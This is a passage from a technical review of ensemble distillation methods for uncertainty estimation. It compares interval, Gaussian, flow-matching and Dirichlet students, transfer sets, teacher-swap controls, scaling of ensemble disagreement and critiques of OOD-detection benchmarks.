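Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, have the student output a range of probabilities for each class. The range runs from the lowest probability that any member gives the class, $l_k$, to the highest, $h_k$. A single prediction comes from going the same fraction $w$ of the way up every interval:

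$$p^*_k=l_k+w\,(h_k-l_k),\qquad w=\frac{1-\sum_k l_k}{\sum_k(h_k-l_k)} .$$

The student outputs $p^*$, the interval lengths $\Delta_k=h_k-l_k$ and $w$, which makes $2K+1$ numbers. With hats for the student's outputs, the loss for one image is

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln\hat p^*_k+\sum_k(\Delta_k-\hat\Delta_k)^2+(w-\hat w)^2 .$$

Knowledge uncertainty is the highest entropy of any prediction within the intervals minus the lowest. For two members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this is 0.37 nats, the same as $U$. But the intervals don't record how many members made each prediction. In the earlier example of nine members at (0.99, 0.01) and one at (0.01, 0.99), both intervals run from 0.01 to 0.99. The combined prediction is (0.5, 0.5), although the ensemble's average is (0.89, 0.11). The knowledge uncertainty is 0.64 nats, whereas $U$ is 0.29.

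Wang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images as transfer inputs, with augmentation they describe only as standard. They softened the members' predictions, which serve as the targets, with a temperature of 2.5. For the earlier pair of members whose correct logits lead by 8 and 6, this makes the interval about 20 times as wide. The student learns these wider intervals, and detection was worse at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature may therefore recover some hidden disagreement without new images.

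The next table shows AUROCs for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from street numbers, using ensembles of five models. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is based on total uncertainty and the second on knowledge uncertainty.

| Network | Ensemble | Average-distilled | Dirichlet student | Interval student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 91.1 | 91.0 / 90.9 | 92.5 / 93.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.8 / 87.6 | 89.2 | 87.5 / 87.8 | 88.8 / 88.7 |
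| ResNet-50, pretrained | 94.9 / 89.5 | 94.0 | 88.8 / 86.8 | 94.8 / 96.7 |

The interval student often detects better than its own teacher, so better detection does not by itself show that the student preserved more of the ensemble's disagreement. Part of the advantage may come from the uncertainty measure, because Wang and colleagues score the student by the range of entropies within its intervals but score the ensemble by $U$. Scoring the ensemble by the interval measure as well would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of distillation. The student also did not clearly improve with larger ensembles of up to 30 members, although the ensembles themselves did. The Dirichlet student on ResNet-50 is a weak comparison because it classified only 80% of the test images correctly.

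The intervals did not improve calibration on ordinary images. With VGG-16, the student's ECE was 6.7%, compared with 6.4% for a single network and 1.5% for the ensemble. Wang and colleagues used corrupted CIFAR-10 images only as unfamiliar inputs to detect and did not measure calibration on them. The VGG-16 student detected these images with an AUROC of 96.5%, the same as the ensemble's with total uncertainty. Both scores are higher than those for street numbers, which is odd because the mildest corruptions barely change an image.

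A second shift test used slides of lymph-node tissue. The networks learned to recognize tumors on slides from one make of scanner, and the test slides came from two other makes. Wang and colleagues rejected the most uncertain cases first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. The student scored 97.1% and the ensemble at most 96.6%. The method may be harder to use with 100 or 1,000 classes, where most probabilities are close to zero, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

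### Members as draws from a Gaussian process

Sehyun Park and colleagues, whose student had a lower NLL than LatentBE on CIFAR-100, treat each member as a random draw from one model. For a single numerical output, the model is

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^{\top}z .$$

The student network outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and a short list of numbers $\Phi(x)$. The list $z$ contains standard normal random numbers and stays the same for every input, so each $z$ defines a complete member. The variance of the members at $x$ is $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert^2$.

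Nobody knows which $z$ belongs to which real member, so training uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden values and fitting the model. Let $f_i$ be member $i$'s predictions on all transfer inputs, $\mu$ and $\Phi$ the student's outputs on the same inputs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a small noise term. The estimate of the member's hidden values is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]=\Big(I+\frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\Phi^{\top}(f_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2} .$$

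Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the expected value of $\sum_i\lVert f_i-\mu-\Phi z_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, and the cycle repeats. This procedure can settle on a poor solution, so it starts from the result of a separate pretraining stage.

The three teachers that predict $x_1+a\,x_2$ fit this form exactly, with $\mu=x_1$ and $\Phi$ proportional to $x_2$. But if every transfer input has $x_2=0$, training does not determine $\Phi$ where $x_2\neq 0$, so even an ideal output does not solve that problem.

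For classification, the student draws logits as $\mu(x)+LZ\Phi(x)$, where $Z$ is a random matrix and $L$ a learned one. Their covariance is $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert^2LL^{\top}$, so the student can vary the overall amount of disagreement from image to image, but not its pattern across the classes. If the members are split between cat and dog on one image and between truck and ship on another, the student has to fit both with the same pattern. The mean logits partly compensate for this, since a class with a very low mean rarely gets much probability.

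In the regression experiments, the transfer inputs were the ensemble's own training data. For the CIFAR experiments, Park and colleagues specify neither the transfer images nor the augmentation. Their detection results therefore cannot show what the output achieves with training images alone. These are the AUROCs by knowledge uncertainty for CIFAR-10 ensembles:

| OOD images | Shared-body student | Separate small students | Dirichlet, proxy targets | Gaussian student | Ensemble |
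|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers | 71.8% | 90.9% | 84.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.4% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.1% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 94.0% |

The shared-body student, whose branches split only at the last layer, is by far the worst. If all the students learned from the same images, the form of the output matters a great deal. The best output depends on the test. The Gaussian student nearly matches the ensemble on street numbers, but the Dirichlet student is slightly ahead on the other two sets.

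On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the Gaussian student had a lower NLL than the Dirichlet student (0.225 against 0.286) but a higher ECE (2.8% against 2.1%). This contradicts Park and colleagues' claim that their method is consistently better. Their experiment on distribution shift does not test calibration under dataset shift, because they reversed the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes and retrained the last layer without changing the images.

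### Generating the members' logits

Jonggeon Park and colleagues, a different group, avoid choosing a family of distributions. Their student is a small network that turns random noise into logits, using a technique called flow matching. Let $z_1$ be one member's logits for an image $x$, and let $z_0$ be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. For a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, the point $z_t=t\,z_1+(1-t)\,z_0$ lies on the straight line between them. The student $u$ learns which way to move from that point:

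$$L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\lVert u(t,z_t,x)-(z_1-z_0)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda(t)$ weights the different times. To sample a prediction, one starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction, which takes as few as two steps. The samples can form several separate clusters, so the student can in principle represent members that are split into camps.

The student receives the image as features from one frozen member of the ensemble. The finished system therefore contains one full network plus about 0.3 million extra parameters. The full network processes each image only once, and additional samples take little extra time. In the CIFAR-100 setup, the full network took 1.4 milliseconds for one image, while the small network evaluated 256 samples in 0.1 milliseconds.

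The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The shifted images are newer or differently collected photographs of the same classes, and the figures are averages over three such sets. The AUROC compares 1,000 test images with 1,000 images of street numbers.

| | Single network | Average-distilled | Dirichlet, proxy targets | Noise-input student | Flow student | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
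| NLL, ordinary | 0.289 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.167 |
| ECE, ordinary | 4.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| NLL, shifted | 0.875 | 0.640 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 0.604 | 0.551 |
| ECE, shifted | 13.7% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| AUROC | 89.3% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.5% |

The flow student has the lowest NLL of the students and nearly matches the ensemble at detection. Penso and colleagues' noise-input student detects street numbers about as well and has a lower ECE on shifted images, but it is less accurate. The transfer set used for these scores is not given in the main text, so the scores cannot be attributed to the student's output alone.

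Comparisons between student outputs also vary across studies. Proxy targets gave better calibration under shift than average distillation on ImageNet, but worse calibration here. The Gaussian group's flow student reached 64.2% accuracy and an NLL of 1.674 on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.1% and 0.932 in the paper that introduced the method. The two groups used different ensembles and networks.

### Changing the inputs while keeping the student

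Two of the 2025 studies varied the transfer set with the student fixed. Jonggeon Park and colleagues trained Dirichlet, noise-input and flow students on four transfer sets for CIFAR-10, and measured the variance between the members' predictions on each set. The variance was 0.0018 on plain training images, 0.0355 on blended ones, and 0.0948 on images that were both blended and distorted with RandAugment. It was 0.1436 on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, after they removed the images that came from CIFAR-10. For comparison, the variance on ordinary held-out images was 0.0436, about 24 times the figure for plain training images.

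With plain training images, all three kinds of student gained less than the ensemble did from averaging their varied predictions, so changing the output was not enough. As the variance in the transfer set increased, every kind of student produced more varied predictions on test images, but their NLL did not always improve. The Dirichlet student did best with blended images, and the noise-input student did best with blended and distorted ones. Only the flow student kept improving up to CINIC-10. More disagreement in the transfer set thus helps only to the extent that the student can reproduce it accurately. CINIC-10 also adds new photographs of familiar classes, so part of the flow student's last improvement may come from training on those extra images.

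Sehyun Park and colleagues compared inputs for their Gaussian student on a small regression task, predicting Boston house prices. They trained the ensemble on 45% of the data and kept another 45% for distillation. All four transfer sets were the same size.

| Transfer inputs | NLL on test data |
|---|---|
| Ensemble's training data | 2.63 |
| Blends of the training data | 2.80 |
| Held-out data | 2.48 |
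| Blends of the held-out data | 2.61 |

Held-out inputs helped even though they did not outnumber the training inputs. Using only 40% of the held-out data gave an NLL of 2.56, which was better than using all the training data. Blending made the results worse in both cases, although it had usually helped with photographs. A blend of two houses may have a combination of features that no real house has, which would move the transfer inputs further from the test data.

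Both comparisons used ordinary test data. The closest equivalent for out-of-distribution detection is still Malinin and colleagues' 2019 experiment with auxiliary images. Neither 2025 study reports how learning from plain training images rather than more varied ones affects how well a flow or Gaussian student recognizes street numbers, or its calibration under dataset shift.

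## Testing whether the student's uncertainty comes from its teacher

Some distilled students, such as the interval student of Wang and colleagues, detect unfamiliar inputs better than their ensembles do, so they cannot have learned this by copying alone. Any training target below full certainty can make a network less confident, whether the target comes from an ensemble or from a fixed rule. Determining how the ensemble affects a student's uncertainty therefore requires comparing that student with one trained by a different teacher and one trained without a teacher.

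### Swapping the teacher

Mahmoud Abbasi made both comparisons in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, a study from September 2026. The classifiers are neural networks that identify which web service an encrypted internet connection belongs to, mainly from the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. The data come from a year of traffic on the Czech national research network. The neural networks learned 102 services, and 19 others served as unknowns in the tests. Abbasi fixed the design and ten hypotheses before computing any test results, and the results supported two of the hypotheses.

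One teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and the other was a single wider network with 10.3 million. They were almost equally accurate, with macro-F1 scores of 86.0% and 85.5%. (Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses for each service and averages over services.) Abbasi distilled each teacher into a student with 101,000 parameters, repeated this for three training periods, and tested the networks for up to 35 weeks afterwards.

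The main measure of familiarity was the energy score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when a network's logits are large. If a student inherits its teacher's sense of what is unfamiliar, the two should rank connections similarly. However, even a student trained without a teacher ranked them more like the ensemble (a rank correlation of 0.749) than like the single network (0.707), probably because an average over five networks is more typical. Abbasi therefore subtracted this preference. With $\rho$ for the rank correlation, $s$ for the distilled student and $d$ for the student without a teacher, the shift is

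$$\big[\rho(s,\text{own})-\rho(s,\text{other})\big]-\big[\rho(d,\text{own})-\rho(d,\text{other})\big].$$

At a distillation temperature of 4, the single network's students shifted toward their teacher by 0.026, and the ensemble's students shifted toward theirs by 0.007. At a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy, both shifts were practically zero, because the teachers' targets are then nearly certain.

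The ensemble's shift of 0.007 is small and came entirely from two of the three training periods. Abbasi also found that the student without a teacher happened to prefer one ensemble member over another by a median of 0.006. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the shift already subtracts such a preference.

Abbasi added further tests after seeing these results, and they gave clearer evidence. Two students, each trained on a different member of the ensemble, shifted toward their own member by 0.022 and 0.019, although the members differed only in their random seeds. A student trained only on the ensemble's top choice for each connection did not shift at all, so the inherited pattern must come from the other probabilities. Averaging the members may remove part of what is particular to each, which would explain why students inherited less from the ensemble than from single members.

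### What students learned without a teacher

An inherited pattern is useful only if it improves the student. Abbasi compared the distilled students with two controls that had no teacher. He trained one on the labels and then applied temperature scaling. He trained the other with label smoothing, which took 5% of the probability from the correct class and spread it evenly over all classes.

The table gives averages over all 18 test windows. NLL is measured after temperature scaling. The last column gives each network's AUROC gain, in points, over the student trained on labels when the detector uses the network's internal features instead of its outputs.

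| | Macro-F1 | AUROC, energy | AUROC, top probability | NLL | Feature-based gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 86.0% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 0.447 | +7.3 |
| Student, labels and temperature scaling | 80.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.609 | 0 |
| Student, label smoothing | 79.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 0.561 | +8.7 |
| Distilled from the ensemble, temperature 1 | 80.6% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 0.601 | −0.3 |
| Distilled from the ensemble, temperature 4 | 79.0% | 80.9% | 82.4% | 0.565 | +7.6 |
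| Dirichlet, proxy targets | 80.1% | 74.2% | 83.5% | 0.563 | +7.4 |

At a temperature of 1, distillation was no better at detection than temperature scaling. At a temperature of 4, distillation lowered the student's NLL, but label smoothing lowered it slightly more, and the distilled student's energy-based detection got worse.

The distilled student inherited some of that loss from the ensemble. On unknown services that resemble known ones, energy AUROC was 84.6% for the student trained on labels, 80.5% for the ensemble, and 78.8% for the student distilled at a temperature of 4.

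Students can also inherit overconfidence. In another experiment, Abbasi gave some teachers an extra input that revealed part of the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Their students never saw this input, yet their ECE was 0.9 points higher than that of students whose teachers didn't have it. Their detection improved by 2 points, so worse calibration does not imply worse detection.

### Detection over 35 weeks

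The ensemble's advantage over the small student shrank as the traffic changed, although Abbasi had expected it to grow. After the earliest training period, the ensemble's energy AUROC fell from 86.9% to 78.4% over the 35 weeks, while that of the student distilled at a temperature of 1 fell from 85.4% to 79.3%. The student overtook the ensemble in two of the three training periods. When the score was the top probability, the gap also narrowed, but the ensemble stayed ahead.

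This is not evidence that the student inherited a durable skill, since distillation at a temperature of 1 had passed on nothing specific to the teacher. Averaging five energy scores does not explain the ensemble's decline either, because its members declined at the same rate individually. Abbasi suggests that larger networks fit more of the temporary features of the training period. All the students also became much less accurate, with macro-F1 falling from about 90% to 69%.

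### A detector based on features

By energy score, the ensemble was no better at detection than the student trained on labels, so there was no advantage to inherit. Abbasi therefore tried a second kind of detector. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers in a network's last hidden layer, $\mu_c$ its average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes, the Mahalanobis score is

$$\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

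This score is large when the features are far from those of every known class. The ensemble had an advantage of 7.3 points on it. The student distilled at a temperature of 4 recovered all of that advantage, and the student distilled at 1 recovered none. But label smoothing recovered more without a teacher, so the ability does not depend on having one. The comparison with the ensemble is only approximate, because the ensemble's members have 600 features each and the students have 128.

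### The distribution-distilled student

The Dirichlet student, which learned from proxy targets, had an energy AUROC of 74.2%, the lowest of any network in the study and 9.2 points below that of the student distilled at a temperature of 1. The two students' AUROCs differed by only 0.8 points when computed from top probability, and the Dirichlet student's was 7.7 points higher when computed from features.

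Abbasi says the cause is a cap of 10,000 on the target's concentration, which distorts the scale of the logits but leaves the features intact. The proxy formula shows how this could happen. With 102 classes, the target reaches the cap once the disagreement measure $R$ falls below about 0.005 nats, so all connections with less disagreement have the same target concentration. In the original version of the method, the energy score depends only on the student's total concentration, so it would have little basis for ranking these connections.

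The ensemble may also have contained little disagreement for the student to learn. Abbasi notes that the members disagreed little, and therefore concludes that proxy targets failed with a low-diversity ensemble on a task with about 100 classes, not that the result refutes distribution distillation. The evidence for low disagreement is indirect. The members' average AUROC was within 1.5 points of the ensemble's, but two networks can have the same AUROC and still disagree about many inputs.

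Abbasi did not vary the transfer set, and other traffic might have revealed more disagreement. The study therefore shows what students inherit from the ensemble when distilled on ordinary training inputs, but not whether better inputs would change that.

### A student that detects better than its teacher

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk found a much larger gap between student and teacher in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), this time in the student's favor. Their teacher is a single language model, Mistral 7B, that answers the same question under several differently worded prompts. Each prompt acts as an ensemble member, and the answers are combined using weights fitted on a small labeled set. The students are copies of the same model with a few additional trained parameters. They are given only one prompt, which makes them 11 to 36 times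 faster than the teacher.

The students learned from 10,000 Amazon product reviews, which the teacher classifies as positive or negative. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing Amazon reviews from other text. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is based on total uncertainty and the second on knowledge uncertainty.

| Other text | Prompt ensemble | Average-distilled student | Dirichlet student |
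|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40 / 47 | 45 | 82 / 82 |
| YouTube comments | 86 / 89 | 92 | 96 / 90 |
| Yahoo questions | 90 / 92 | 83 | 100 / 95 |

On film reviews, the teacher does worse than guessing, while the Dirichlet student reaches 82%. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 40% or 47%. Nemani and colleagues accept this and say only side effects of training can explain the student's advantage, such as early stopping or the regularizing effect of the Dirichlet output. They stopped training when the student's NLL on the true labels no longer improved, so the labels influenced which version of the student they kept. The Dirichlet student trained for about four passes through the reviews and the average-distilled student for one.

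The average uncertainties also suggest that the Dirichlet student did not reproduce the disagreement between prompts. On YouTube comments, the student's flatter predictions raised its data uncertainty to 0.57 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.17, but its knowledge uncertainty was only 0.03, compared with 0.08. On Yahoo questions, its knowledge uncertainty was 0.08, compared with the teacher's 0.13. Nemani and colleagues write that both kinds of uncertainty rose in the student, but knowledge uncertainty fell in both cases.

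The number of classes is a simpler explanation for the 100% on Yahoo questions. Yahoo questions have ten possible classes and Amazon reviews have two, so entropy can reach 2.30 nats for a question but only 0.69 for a review. The student's average entropy on the questions was 2.16, close to the maximum. A student that gave every class the same probability would also have separated the two sets perfectly.

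The study shows that the student's extra detection ability did not come from the teacher. Without a student trained on labels alone or with label smoothing, it cannot identify which part of the training produced that ability.

### Teachers that barely disagree

Adding or changing transfer inputs can help when the members agree on the training inputs but disagree elsewhere. If they agree everywhere, the ensemble behaves like a single network. Auxiliary images, blends and held-out predictions then all give the student the same target from every member. A gradient-based search for disagreement also fails, because the disagreement is zero everywhere and so is its gradient. One can check for this before distilling by computing the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty on some candidate inputs.

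BatchEnsemble would be such a teacher, since its branches almost never disagreed in the tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, even on unfamiliar inputs.

Large models may also provide less disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared language models of many sizes, mostly in pairs. They measured spread, which is how much the loss falls when one averages the members' log probabilities. It equals the average KL divergence of the members from the combined prediction. For models with $N$ parameters, they found

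$$\text{spread}\propto N^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma\approx 0.08\text{ to }0.20 .$$

Models with ten times as many parameters therefore have 17% to 37% less spread.

Sharing part of the training reduces spread far more. Members that separate halfway through training have about 63% less spread than independent members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested LoRA ensembles, whose members share a pretrained network and differ only in small added matrices. These had between a quarter and half the spread of members that separated at the same point but continued to train all their weights. This is a problem for distillation because few people can afford to pretrain several large models, so ensembles of large models usually share most of their training.

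The choice of inputs still matters for large models. Spread could be several times higher on specialized material, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary text, and it was increasingly concentrated on words that are hard to predict. A transfer set of easy text could therefore hide most of the remaining disagreement.

A smaller spread can also be just as informative about an ensemble's errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that as models get larger, the errors all members share shrink faster than the spread does, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the avoidable error. The size of this effect depends on their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

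The trend is less clear for images. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowledge uncertainty fell as vision transformers got larger, but that the result for residual networks depended on the method. These size comparisons used approximations based on a single training run, so they are weaker evidence about separately trained ensemble members. For ensembles, Rosso and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that uncertainty follows a power law. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave meaningful knowledge uncertainty.

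Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, like an ensemble, so that several wide networks become alike. Kirsch showed the averaging effect in explicit ensembles by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and comparing the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew larger, they disagreed less and their AUROC on street numbers slowly fell.

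With wider networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement also fell, but the AUROC for recognizing pictures of clothing rose slightly. AUROC can therefore improve while disagreement shrinks, so a student's AUROC doesn't measure how much of the ensemble's disagreement the student has kept.

### Whether OOD detection is a sound test

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make a broader objection. They argue that common measures of knowledge uncertainty estimate a model's regret, which is how much worse its prediction is than the best possible one. If the true class probabilities for an input are $p^*$ and the model predicts $q$, its regret under the usual loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$. The best possible score for OOD detection is a different quantity,

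$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how often the input occurs in the unfamiliar source to how often it occurs in the familiar one. This ratio does not depend on the model's errors, and it changes whenever someone picks another unfamiliar dataset. An ensemble's disagreement about an input stays the same.

The film reviews come from a different source than the Amazon reviews, so a perfect OOD detector would flag them all. But the same language model, with prompt weights fitted to film reviews, classified 95.5% of them correctly, compared with 95.9% of the Amazon reviews. A teacher that is confident about film reviews therefore fails the detection test, even though its confidence may be justified. Most of the warnings behind the Dirichlet student's 82% could be unnecessary.

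To see whether the two tests agree, Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by each. They estimated the true probabilities from about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The correlation between the rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 when they came from less similar images. Random variation does not explain this, since regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On five other image datasets where the regret rankings were also stable between runs, the median correlation was 0.21. On a dataset of faces with guesses of each person's age, however, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

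The regret test also has limits. It needs repeated human labels, and it only covers familiar kinds of input. An image of a street number has no correct class for a classifier of animals and vehicles, so the classifier's regret on it is undefined. Regret also includes errors that all ensemble members share, which no measure of disagreement can detect. Paplhám and colleagues did not test distilled students, so their rankings do not show which student comes closest to its ensemble.

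Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a related objection that also applies to feature-based detectors. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. They also found that the features most useful for recognizing one unfamiliar dataset can be worse than the full set for recognizing another. A feature-based gain like the one in the traffic study may therefore not carry over to other unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not solve the problem, because uncertainty about an input's class differs from unfamiliarity with the input.

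To test whether the student's knowledge uncertainty comes from its teacher, one would measure how closely it matches the ensemble's across individual inputs, then subtract how closely it matches that of an equally accurate ensemble that did not teach the student. No one seems to have done this with different transfer sets. Someone who needs to detect a particular kind of unfamiliar input should still measure AUROC on inputs of that kind, whether or not the student's ability comes from its teacher.
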